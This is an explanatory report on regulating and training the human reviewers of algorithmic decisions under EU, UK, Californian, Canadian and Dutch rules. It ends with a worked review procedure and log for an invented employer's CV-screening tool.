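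The law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that systems on the market before the December 2027 date will fall under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them. According to the regulation's preamble, further units of the same model can also enter the market without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A provider could therefore still sell an unchanged hiring tool in 2028 that gives managers no useful way to understand its scores. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 at the latest.

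The new dates don't affect the SCHUFA ruling, which the Austrian judges applied to the employment service's scores, because that ruling is based on the GDPR.

### A draft standard on human oversight

A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first such standard in July. It covers providers' quality management and became applicable on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

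The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft as far as public records show. The German standards institute DIN published the draft on August 7, 2026, as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with comments due by October 7. Its contents list includes clauses on reviewing outputs afterwards, responding to alerts, testing for automation bias and training material for reviewers. It also lists clauses on reviewers' competence and independence for remote biometric identification, which may settle how separate the two checks must be.

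There is no heading about agreement between reviewers. The clause on testing for automation bias starts on the same page as the clauses before and after it, so its instructions are probably short.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track that skips the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well and leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, a gap that someone pointed out in September 2026 may remain in the first edition.

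This standard is harder to write than one for an electrical plug. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can press an override button to confirm that it works, but to test whether people press it at the right times, the inspector would need typical reviewers, a realistic workload and cases with known answers. The result would apply only to those conditions, and a deployer with half as many reviewers might get a much worse one.

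### The UK's three articles

In the UK, the main question is whether a person took part in the decision at all. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that Article 22A of the UK GDPR covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Automatically rejecting a job applicant would normally qualify.

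Article 22B restricts these decisions when they rely on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The organisation then needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority. When they use other data, British organisations have more freedom than those under the EU's GDPR, which generally prohibits solely automated decisions, with some exceptions.

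The safeguards in Article 22C require organisations to tell people about the decision, let them make representations, give them human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result.

An applicant has no right to these safeguards if a manager properly considered the application before rejecting it. An employer that wrongly believes its managers do this may therefore provide neither a real review nor the safeguards, as the ICO found in its study of employers.

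### The ICO's conditions for a reviewer

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 says that human intervention "cannot be tokenistic". Reviewers should be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's outputs, limitations and risks, including bias. They should also have all the data behind the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of how they reviewed the decision.

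Nearly all of these conditions use "should", which in ICO guidance marks what the regulator expects an organisation to do unless it has a good reason not to. "Must" marks a legal requirement, and the draft uses it for the basic requirement that a person reviews the decision and could change it. An employer with an untrained reviewer hasn't automatically broken the law, but it would struggle to show that someone who can't interpret the score carried out a real review.

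Organisations also "must" apply the safeguards consistently and not on an ad hoc basis. This requirement is about access to the safeguards, not whether reviewers agree. For example, an employer applies the safeguards inconsistently if two rejected applicants ask for a review and it grants only one request because that applicant complained more forcefully. If both get a review, and two reviewers reach opposite conclusions about nearly identical files, the employer has still offered both applicants the same safeguard. The different outcomes might still raise a question of fairness under other parts of data protection law.

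Spot checks don't satisfy the right to human intervention, because the person affected exercises that right after learning about the decision. Even an employer that rechecked every rejection would miss the applicant's own explanation, such as that their microphone was broken.

Organisations must act on a request within one month, or within three if it is complex. This may be too slow to help in hiring, because an applicant who wins a review after eight weeks may find that the employer has filled the job. The ICO suggests that organisations consider how far people can reverse a decision's effects within a certain time, but the draft doesn't tell employers to keep a vacancy open.

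The ICO has closed its consultation, but the final guidance does not appear to be out, so the conditions for reviewers could still change.

### California's three tests

California's privacy regulations, which the California Privacy Protection Agency completed in 2025, include a short definition of human involvement. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology. Significant decisions include those about hiring, lending, housing, education and healthcare.

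A business counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews and analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The British manager who glanced at candidates rated red would probably fail the second test, because the manager didn't read their answers, which were available. A manager who read every answer but needed a director's permission to invite anyone rated red would arguably fail the third test.

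The definition requires knowledge but not training. A reviewer who learned to interpret the scores on the job would qualify, but a two-day course would not be enough for someone who still misreads them. This seems better than requiring a set number of training hours, but the definition doesn't include a way to test what the reviewer knows.

It also does not require the reviewer to keep a record. A careful business would keep one anyway, because a reviewer who meets all three conditions takes the decision outside the rules on automated technology. If a regulator later disputes that the reviewer met them, a record of what the reviewer opened and why they agreed with the score would be far more convincing than a job description.

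A business that makes automated decisions must generally let people opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. As in the UK, a business can therefore involve a person before or after the decision.

### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, even when a system only assists an official. A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. The training and the reviewer's role depend on the level.

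| Level | Likely effect of a decision | Training | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | Little impact, reversible and brief | No specific requirement | The system may make it |
| **II** | Moderate, probably reversible | Documentation on how the system works | The system may make it |
| **III** | High, difficult to reverse | Documentation and training courses | A person must make it |
| **IV** | Very high, irreversible | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | A person must make it |

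The directive is the only one of these four sets of rules that states when training must be repeated. Spending more on reviewers when a mistake would be harder to undo also makes sense. But verifying that officials completed a course doesn't show that they learned to catch errors. The Australian staff who took a half-day course in face matching would have passed that check, but they became no more accurate.

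At level II and above, outside experts or other qualified specialists must review the system before the department uses it. This peer review could find a faulty formula like the one in the Polish profiling system, but it doesn't test the officials. The directive also requires departments to document the system's decisions, and the questionnaire asks whether they have a process for logging overrides.

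None of the four sets of rules describes a reviewer's training in much detail, although the Dutch regulator's draft guide begins to.

### Why no law requires reviewers to agree

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle. The Act has no matching rule for the people who review the systems' output, even though disagreements between reviewers can decide whether someone gets a job.

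In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents on AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave organisations to make important choices about which measures to use and what results are acceptable. Yorke checked all the coding alone, with AI assistance. The analysis excludes drafts, so it doesn't cover the ICO's new guidance.

Yorke also shows how much such choices can matter. Eight versions of a GPT-4o setup sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic, with accuracy between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule for sending uncertain answers to a human reviewer. It flagged 0.9% of answers in one version and 41% in another, or roughly 11 and 490 questions. An organisation could truthfully report that a person checks every uncertain answer in both cases. (The confidence scores were crude, and some came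 from a point before the system had reached its final answer, so a better method might narrow the range.)

Organisations need some discretion, because a sensible level of agreement for face matching may be unrealistic for judging clinical harm. A legal minimum for agreement could also encourage reviewers to accept every output, right or wrong. In Yorke's experiment, all eight versions gave the same answer on 191 questions, and each of those answers differed from the human coding.

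It would be safer for the law to require organisations to measure agreement between reviewers and act on large differences, without setting a target. An employer could give two managers the same 50 files each year, some with errors added deliberately, and record how often they agreed and which errors they caught. This would take a few hours, and a regulator could ask to see the results. The existing rules allow this, but an organisation can comply with all of them without ever finding out whether its reviewers treat the same case alike.

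### Do oversight duties protect bad systems?

The best-known critic of these duties is Ben Green, whose *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies. He argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to algorithms or override them badly. As a result, he argues, the policies give false reassurance and legitimise faulty or controversial systems. Officials can justify an otherwise unacceptable algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

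The second argument depends partly on the first. If reviewers caught nearly every error, their presence would be a good reason to accept a flawed tool. The evidence is mixed but mostly supports Green. Professionals in the European hiring experiment made more discriminatory choices when they used a biased AI, even though they ignored much of its advice. Austria's employment service won its case largely because of its instructions to advisers, without evidence from national use that the advisers corrected wrong scores.

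Green would require an agency first to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it. In the Polish case, this might have exposed the badly designed formula before clerks had to work with it. Requiring public review of every minor tool would be slow, so a scale like Canada's could help decide which tools need it.

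There is still a good case for keeping the duties. Some reviewers are effective, such as the facial examiners who did much better than ordinary passport staff. A reviewer can also learn facts that the system never had, such as the reason for a gap in a CV. Polish job seekers had no legal right to demand human intervention, and it is hard to see how that helped them. If the duties were abolished, some organisations would keep using the same poor systems with nobody able to correct a mistake.

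Green's criticism is strongest where having a human reviewer releases an organisation from other duties. In the UK and California, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, so organisations have a reason to overstate what their reviewers do. The AI Act creates less of this incentive, because a tool that scores job applicants remains high-risk even when a manager has the final say, and its provider must still manage risks and meet the accuracy requirements. Regulators in the UK and California could reduce the incentive if, before accepting that a person made the decision, they asked for evidence of what reviewers read and how many planted errors they caught.

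## What to teach reviewers: the Dutch regulator's list

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), covers reviewers' training in more detail than the EU, UK, Californian or Canadian rules do. In its guide on meaningful human intervention, the AP lists topics to teach, some of them from draft guidance the ICO published in 2020. Despite its title, the guide is mainly about people who take part in a decision before it takes effect.

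The AP consulted on a draft in March 2025 and published the final guide in July. The topics below come from the draft, and the AP may have reworded some of them since. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the final guide covers the same four areas as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The clearest addition is adequate AI literacy, which Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists among the things reviewers need. The draft listed competence instead, and several organisations raised AI literacy in the consultation.

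Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents the guide as practical help, though the GDPR still binds organisations that ignore the advice. Digital Policy Alert describes parts of the guide as mandatory, which seems too strong.

### Three kinds of knowledge

If a Dutch municipality uses an AI tool to select benefit claims for a closer look, its reviewers need to know something about AI in general, about that tool and about benefits.

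| | A question to ask the reviewer | Who could teach it | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI in general** | Why do people tend to accept a computer's answer? | An outside trainer | Slowly |
| **This system** | What does the tool do when an address is missing? | Its developers, or staff who test it | Whenever the tool changes |
| **The subject** | When may a claimant keep an address secret? | An experienced benefits officer | When the law or policy changes |

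Reviewers who have taken only a general course will know they should be careful, but they won't know which problems to look for. An experienced benefits officer who doesn't understand the tool can still decide the claim, but the AP points out that the officer would have to redo the whole assessment. In fields such as medicine, where one person may be unable to master both the subject and the algorithm, the AP suggests that specialists in each work as a team.

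The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Building AI literacy* (2025) says that AI literacy takes continuous effort and should fit people's roles. The Dutch guide *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025) says that organisations don't have to measure each person's level. Testing reviewers is therefore mostly optional, and a quiz on AI in general would cover only the first row of the table.

### What the algorithm cannot see

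The AP wants reviewers to know which factors matter to a decision and how their expertise complements the algorithm. In one example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, an algorithm treats a very large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma. An address field may also be empty because the person has a protected address.

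An organisation can list the important factors, but the AP says reviewers should have room to add others. Reviewers also need to learn when not to ask for more information, because a request for documents can burden or worry people, and the law restricts the use of some data, such as health information.

To test this, a trainer could give reviewers three files on workers who clocked in late. The first file includes a calendar showing a dentist's appointment, the second contains no explanation, and the third includes a notice that the shift had moved. A well-trained reviewer would settle the first and third cases from the files and contact only the second worker.

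Training should also cover human bias and how far reviewers can tailor a decision to someone's situation. It should not encourage them to serve the organisation's interests, as when an insurer's agent tells reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. The AP suggests having reviewers decide a few cases before they see the algorithm's answers, then comparing their decisions with the algorithm's. This shows whether they form their own judgement, but not whether it is better than the algorithm's.

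Testing reviewers for bias requires a different method, such as giving them pairs of files that are identical except for the name. A few pairs provide little evidence about one reviewer, so it would be fairer to look at the results for a whole team.

### How the answer changes when the inputs change

The AP suggests asking reviewers which inputs matter most and how the output changes when they change. Suppose the municipality's tool adds up points and selects every claim that scores 60 or more:

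| Warning sign | Points |
|---|---|
| **Income differs from the employer's figure by more than 10%** | 40 |
| **Address missing** | 30 |
| **Moved house in the past six months** | 20 |

A claimant who has just moved has a protected address and misplaces a comma when entering her income. The tool gives her a score of 90. Correcting the income lowers her score to 50, and the tool would no longer select her. Filling in the address instead lowers it only to 60, so she would still be selected. A reviewer who has learned only that missing addresses raise the score couldn't predict this difference.

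Tools built with machine learning rarely come with a table of points. A trainer could instead run altered copies of a file through the tool and ask reviewers to predict whether the score will rise or fall.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of consultation responses, reports that some organisations argued meaningful intervention is impossible when nobody can explain the algorithm in terms people understand. That seems too strong when a reviewer can check the answer directly. A face examiner can reject a proposed match without knowing how the software scored it. The objection is more convincing for predictions, such as whether someone will still be unemployed in a year, because the reviewer has no fact to check them against.

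### How often the system is wrong, and about whom

Reviewers should also know how often the algorithm makes mistakes, but a single accuracy figure can mislead them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims contain a serious error. The tool selects 100 claims, of which 40 contain a serious error and 60 don't. It has classified 930 claims correctly, so the municipality can truthfully call it 93% accurate, even though most of the claims it selected contain no serious error.

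A good test question is how many of the next ten selected claims will probably turn out to be fine. The answer is six, and a reviewer who says "one at most" has confused the two figures. The AP asks whether reviewers know basic statistics, which they need for questions like this one.

Its list also includes which groups the algorithm may flag more often, what its limitations are and how to recognise an output likely to be wrong. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends exercises built on known failures. For the municipality, these could include real claims with misplaced commas and protected addresses, mixed with claims the tool had selected for good reason.

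### Too much trust and too little

The AP's list covers automation bias and algorithmic aversion, which is excessive distrust of an algorithm. A reviewer who once saw the tool make an absurd mistake over a comma may start to dismiss its warnings about real differences in income.

Respondents to the consultation added selective automation bias, in which a reviewer follows the algorithm for one group of people and relies on their own judgement for another. Such a reviewer might accept a high risk score for a young claimant but look for an innocent explanation when a pensioner gets the same score.

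Reviewers who can define these biases may still be unable to resist them, as the results for the trained doctors in Lahore suggest. The AP proposes testing reviewers repeatedly with planted errors, which it calls mystery shopping. To test for selective bias, the organisation could attach the same wrong score to otherwise similar files from young and old claimants.

The AP and the EDPS also suggest having reviewers sometimes decide without the system. This tests their knowledge of the subject and shows whether they still have the skill to disagree.

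### Reading the screen

Reviewers have to understand what they see on the screen. A risk score of 0.5, to use the AP's example, means little unless the reviewer knows what it is based on and how it compares with other scores. A red score may suggest that someone has committed fraud when it only means there is a reason to check. The order of a list can also matter. If the screen sorts people alphabetically by town, those in Amsterdam may face more investigations than those in Zoetermeer.

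The simplest test is to sit beside a reviewer and ask what each item on a real screen means, where it came from and what it leaves out. If half the team misreads the same number, changing the screen would probably help more than another course.

The AP also wants training to warn reviewers against routine, and suggests varying how the system presents its output, for example by showing a risk score in one case and only the reasons for concern in the next. The AP acknowledges that this could change the decision itself. That is a serious drawback, because two reviewers could treat the same claimant differently if one saw "high risk" and the other saw "address missing". Having reviewers occasionally decide cases without the algorithm seems a safer way to keep them alert.

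### Rejecting an output and explaining the choice

A reviewer may recognise a mistake and still not know how to correct it. In an AP example, a monitoring system emails a manager about an underperforming employee. The manager sees that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but has never been told how to correct it. An organisation can test whether reviewers know how to make corrections by asking them to reject an output in a practice copy of the system, record why and check that the change has gone through.

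Reviewers should be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. "Accepted because the score was high" only restates the tool's score. "Accepted because the payslip confirms the difference in income and the claimant could not explain it" shows that the reviewer looked at evidence. A trainer could show the written reason to a colleague who hasn't seen the file, and treat it as too vague if the colleague can't tell what the reviewer checked.

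Reviewers also have to know whom to tell about a problem. One respondent advised organisations to write down what a reviewer can do when in doubt about the algorithm or its output. The EDPS recommends a documented way to settle disagreements, whether between two reviewers or between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence. It also recommends that people who supervise a system have the authority to halt it without fear of reprisal. A suitable test question is what to do about the fifth misplaced comma in one morning. A good answer includes reporting the fault as well as correcting the claim, because the fault may be affecting hundreds of other claims.

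### The promise not to punish disagreement

The AP wants training to state explicitly that reviewers can reject an output without negative consequences. The Polish trainer who warned clerks that they would have to explain themselves did the opposite. However, the AP also says that reviewers may face consequences for incorrect decisions, and it does not clearly explain how to reconcile the two. A workable rule would protect any honest judgement based on the file and allow action against reviewers who repeatedly don't open it.

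An anonymous survey might show whether reviewers believe the promise, especially if it asks what happened the last time a colleague disagreed with the system. A quiz can't show this. The organisation could also check whether reviewers who often override the system get worse appraisals than equally accurate colleagues who override it less. Respondents wanted managers to have training too, which makes sense because a team leader's sarcastic remark about somebody's override rate could easily undo an afternoon's training. The EDPS would include refresher sessions for top management.

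According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens summary, respondents also warned, much as Ben Green does, that organisations may blame individual reviewers for errors that result from broader choices. Some suggested a clearer division of responsibilities, and one said larger organisations should put a senior person in charge of the whole process.

Respondents also asked whether organisations could make demands of outside developers or had to accept their choices. This affects training, because a municipality can't teach its reviewers how often a tool errs if the developer won't reveal it and nobody has measured it locally.

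The summary doesn't name respondents or count how many made each point, so it is hard to tell which concerns were common. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) announced its own response, in which it argued that the "mere presence of a human in the loop" is not enough and that reviewers need discretion and competence.

### When to train reviewers again

The AP asks how organisations keep reviewers' knowledge up to date and mentions refresher courses, but sets no interval for them. The EDPS gives a more useful trigger, which is a system update. It says organisations should then reassess how people oversee the system, because a change in the system's logic can make reviewers' earlier training obsolete.

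Suppose the municipality changes its tool so that a missing address adds no points and a recent move adds 50 instead of 20. A reviewer trained on the old version may still look for protected addresses and overlook students, who move often. That reviewer is now worse prepared than a newcomer who has just taken the course.

After each update, the municipality could repeat the questions about changed inputs, which might take ten minutes, and retrain anyone who gets them wrong. It should also repeat the relevant part of the training when benefit law changes or when staff discover a new kind of error. The EDPS recommends using lessons from past failures in training. A fixed annual refresher is still useful for skills that reviewers rarely use, such as halting the system, but a course in November would come too late to prepare them for an update in March.

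### What training Dutch public bodies provide

*Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) is a study of automated risk selection, which uses profiling to decide which people or files deserve extra attention. The Dutch government sent it to parliament in June 2026. The researchers surveyed 86 members of a network of public service providers and held group interviews with 11 providers. Of the 50 organisations that answered whether they used such tools, 22% said they did and 10% didn't know. Only 36 completed the full survey, so the researchers treat its results as indicative.

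Most of the organisations offered e-learning modules that covered this type of tool, sometimes as a compulsory course for frontline staff. Some trained people before they started using a tool. One interviewee complained that courses across central government were always theoretical and gave frontline staff no direction. Another organisation was adapting its training to different groups and had found that frontline staff mainly wanted to learn about the tools through their own cases.

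This suggests that the training was stronger on general knowledge than on the particular system, which most of the AP's test questions are about. Five of ten organisations that used the tools wanted more knowledge. One had started to recruit more highly educated decision-makers because it wanted people who would think critically. Most of the tools were simple decision trees rather than AI, so they should have been relatively easy to explain.

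Some organisations may not have the facts they need to teach. In *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reviewed what the Dutch tax authority had reported about its more than 100 selection tools. For 40% of them, the selection criteria came from general experience, and for almost 15% nobody had recorded where the criteria came from. The tax authority had tested very few of the tools for bias, so a trainer there often could not have told reviewers which groups a tool flagged too often.

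The tax authority reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%. The AP told it to assess whether the intervention was meaningful, and asked for a plan by December 2025.

### Whether being selected changes the review

Nearly all the organisations that Drouen and colleagues interviewed said a person handled each file before any decision. Some staff knew the decision tree used for the selection, while others received no explanation of it. One organisation hid from its advisers both the score and whether a client had been added to the list at random, so that they would approach each client without prejudice.

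An organisation can hide the score and still follow the AP's advice that reviewers should understand the algorithm. It can teach reviewers how the tool works and which mistakes it makes, then withhold a particular person's score until the reviewer has formed a first view.

Random files help too, but a few of them won't change reviewers' expectations much. Suppose 50% of selected files and 5% of random files contain a violation. In a list of 80 selected and 20 random files, 41 would contain a violation, compared with 50 in a list of 100 selected files, so reviewers would still have good reason to expect violations.

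Many of the organisations insisted that selection had no effect on how staff judged a file. Drouen and colleagues found that the organisations offered no evidence for this. They asked whether an official who knows about the selection might look at the file more strictly, but couldn't answer the question because they had not observed anyone at work.

The Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) was less cautious. Its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) warns that the findings do not apply to public services in general, but also states that meaningful human intervention always takes place between selection and decision in the practice studied. The interviews show only that organisations believed this. An annex to the same letter, *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, agrees that the effect of selection on staff needs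 more research.

In its *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026), the providers' network, NPD, accepted the study's conclusions. It asked for time to put the safeguards in place and argued that stopping the tools could endanger public services. That risk may justify phasing in improvements, but organisations can still test their reviewers now.

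An organisation could give two groups of reviewers the same 100 files, telling one group that the tool had selected the files and the other that the files were a random sample. If the first group found violations in 30 files and the second in 20, and the gap persisted with more reviewers, then what reviewers were told about the selection would be changing their judgement. The organisation could repeat the test after training to see whether the gap narrowed.

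## A written review procedure, worked through

The AP's list covers what reviewers should know, while the ICO's *Human review*, a page in its AI audit toolkit, covers what an organisation should have them do and write down. The ICO expects a documented test plan with a sampling method and an acceptable error rate, a log of overrides with reasons, a manageable caseload for reviewers, and reports to senior management. It lists standard review procedures and checklists only as "options to consider", along with a fallback in case the system proves unreliable.

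This example uses an invented employer and made-up figures to show how these controls might fit together. The employer uses a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100. Each month the tool processes 2,000 applications, passes the 500 that score 60 or more to a hiring manager, and rejects the other 1,500. Rejection emails wait a week so that three experienced recruiters can check some of the rejections first. A proper check takes 12 minutes.

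Nobody will look at most of the rejections, so under the ICO's draft guidance they count as solely automated decisions. The employer tells applicants this and offers a human review to anyone who asks. The procedure is a quality check in addition to those safeguards.

### Choosing the cases

The test plan starts by defining an error, which here means rejecting someone who meets every essential requirement in the job advert. Each month the reviewers receive:

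- 100 rejections chosen at random
- about 80 rejections chosen because of a warning sign, either a score of 58 or 59 or text the tool couldn't read
- 40 applications that the tool passed

The passed applications make it harder for reviewers to guess what the tool decided, though they will soon notice that most of their files are rejections.

The random sample has to be fairly large to be useful. If 5% of rejections are wrong, each random case has a 95% chance of being correct, so the chance that 20 cases are all correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The last column of the table gives the highest error rate that is still plausible when a sample contains no errors. At that rate, such a sample would turn up only 5% of the time.

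| Random rejections checked | Chance of no errors if 5% are wrong | 95% upper limit if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|
| **20** | 36% | 14% |
| **100** | 0.6% | 3% |
| **300** | Less than 0.001% | 1% |

An employer that checks 20 files and finds no errors could still have a tool that wrongly rejects 75 people a month. The hypothetical employer combines three months of random cases to get a sample of 300, which works only if the tool doesn't change during those months.

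The employer also plans to stop automatic rejections if reviewers find more than six errors in 300 random cases. A tool that wrongly rejects 1% of people would trigger this rule by chance about 3% of the time. If reviewers recognise every error they see, a tool that wrongly rejects 4% would trigger it about 96% of the time.

### A first judgement before the score

The reviewer reads the CV and cover letter while the screen hides the score and the reason for choosing the case, then records a provisional answer, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes the same sequence for accountants, but leaves open whether it reduces harmful reliance on AI or entrenches a wrong first impression.

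The most relevant experiments suggest that judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment helps less than one might hope. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. Half gave their own judgement before seeing an AI's assessment, and half saw the assessment first. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence.

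| When the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in their own judgement | 66% | 37% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

People who judged first made much better initial judgements, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw the AI's wrong answer. The remaining gap of nine points could easily be due to chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt, as if compromising between their own judgement and the AI's.

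A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. About 31% of those who judged first got all three misleading cases right after seeing the AI's assessment, compared with 30% of the others. The participants were members of the public, so professional recruiters might stick to their judgements more firmly.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists also moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's on average, whether this made the estimates better or worse, and the AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure. A recruiter who would have given an applicant 70 and then sees the AI's score of 40 might settle on 55, which is a rejection.

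Judging first may also lead to worse decisions when the AI is good. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, found average scores of 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher (95% interval 1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually wise in that trial. We can learn little from this result about how reviewers would handle the AI's mistakes.

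A better reason to record a first judgement is that it shows when a reviewer defers to the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that a simple agreement rate can't distinguish people who independently reach the AI's answer from people who defer to it. Researchers therefore also measure the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their own answer for the AI's.

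In one month, the invented employer's reviewers initially disagree with the tool in 28 of 220 cases. They switch to its answer in 10 of those 28, a switch fraction of 36%. If they hadn't recorded their first judgements, the log would show only that the reviewers and the tool agreed in 202 cases, or 92%.

Some of those ten switches will be sensible, because the tool may have accounted for a requirement that the reviewer overlooked. The procedure therefore allows switches but sends each one to a second reviewer. Agudo and colleagues similarly want a third party to make the final decision when a person and an AI disagree.

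The reviewer's confidence level helps decide which switches to examine first. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants adopted the AI's conflicting answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own answer and 36% of the time when they were most confident. A reviewer who was 90% sure and still switched ought to have found something specific in the file.

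### The checklist

The screen now shows the score and the tool's summary of the CV. The reviewer answers four questions:

1. Does the summary include every job and qualification in the CV?
2. Do its dates and totals match the CV?
3. Does the cover letter explain anything that counted against the applicant?
4. If the tool made a mistake, could the same mistake affect other people?

The questions are specific because it is easy to answer yes to a general one like "Is the score reasonable?" The procedure's last question keeps a reviewer from correcting a single case and moving on.

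There is little direct evidence that a checklist like this works. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several additions to an AI's advice, including questions that prompted users to reflect on it. The questions seemed to make users think more critically, but users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Asking users how confident they were made no significant difference, while showing them the AI's confidence helped somewhat.

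Other designs look more promising. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) describes several interfaces, including one that warns users and then guides them through verification and an audit, and reports that such designs often improved measures like error detection. It also notes that researchers know little about how ordinary users check AI output. The main argument for the employer's checklist is that reviewers using it will all look at the same things, which earlier experiments suggest they won't do unprompted.

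### Accept, change or escalate

A reviewer accepts a rejection if the file confirms that the applicant does not meet an essential requirement. If the file shows that the applicant meets every requirement, the reviewer changes the result to an invitation. The reviewer escalates a case if the evidence is missing or contradictory, the result may be discriminatory, or a fault could affect other people.

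Escalated cases go to one named person, the system owner, who has a deputy and must reply within a working day. The system owner can stop automatic rejections without asking the hiring department. The ICO wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and wants their job descriptions to include reporting lines that reflect this. A reviewer whose boss is judged on how quickly vacancies close would find it hard to delay a batch of rejections.

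The hiring example from Gaube and colleagues is much less specific at this point. Overseers intervene according to their training, duties and discretion. They document problems by reporting them to one another, but the example doesn't list what a report should contain.

Their framework doesn't require the hiring example to be this loose. In the blank template, organisations describe their decision protocols, escalation procedures and records of reasons. In the air traffic control example, a controller's options range from accepting or modifying an AI recommendation to temporarily disabling part of the system, and the control systems log every action the controller takes. Gaube and colleagues deliberately left the examples uneven to show that the template could suit different fields, so it is fairer to treat the hiring example as a description of roles than as a finished procedure.

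The audio warnings and group-level monitoring in the hiring example also cover every applicant, while the reviewers in the invented case see about one rejection in eight. An employer would do well to have both these automatic checks and human reviewers.

Discretion is useful too, because nobody can list every fault in advance. The invented procedure therefore lets reviewers escalate anything that looks wrong, even if all four checklist answers are satisfactory.

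### The log

Reviewers fill in the same fields whether they accept or change a result. This is a completed entry for an applicant for a payroll job that requires five years' experience:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Case and date** | 0417, March 9, 2026 |
| **Reason for selection** | Warning sign: score of 58 or 59 |
| **Reviewer and time spent** | Reviewer B, 14 minutes |
| **Documents opened** | CV, cover letter |
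| **First judgement** | Invite, 80% confident |
| **Evidence for it** | Nine years in payroll and the required certificate |
| **Tool's output and version** | 58, reject; version 3.2 |
| **Checklist** | Question 2: the summary shows two years' experience, not nine |
| **Final decision** | Change to invite |
| **Reason** | The CV says "since 2019" for the current job, and the tool counted that job as zero months |
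| **Cause** | Work history misread |
| **Follow-up** | Escalated to the system owner the same day |
| **Second review** | Chosen at random; Reviewer C also said invite, without seeing B's entry |

The software can fill in the case number, the version, the time and the documents opened. The reviewer chooses the cause from a short list, so that similar cases are easy to count, and explains it in a sentence.

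When a reviewer accepts the AI's rejection of an applicant, the entry might give the reason as "The advert requires a payroll certificate, and neither the CV nor the letter mentions one." This takes little extra work, because the reviewer has already recorded the evidence for the first judgement. Accepting an output is therefore not much quicker than rejecting it, which avoids some of the imbalance that discouraged corrections in the emissions experiment.

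The ICO's toolkit calls for a log of overrides, and separately for a log of review decisions and the considerations behind them. An employer needs the second log to check whether reviewers agree out of habit, because it includes the cases where they accepted the system's recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) notes the regulators' advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. An employer that keeps no record of acceptances would struggle to prove that its reviewers follow this advice.

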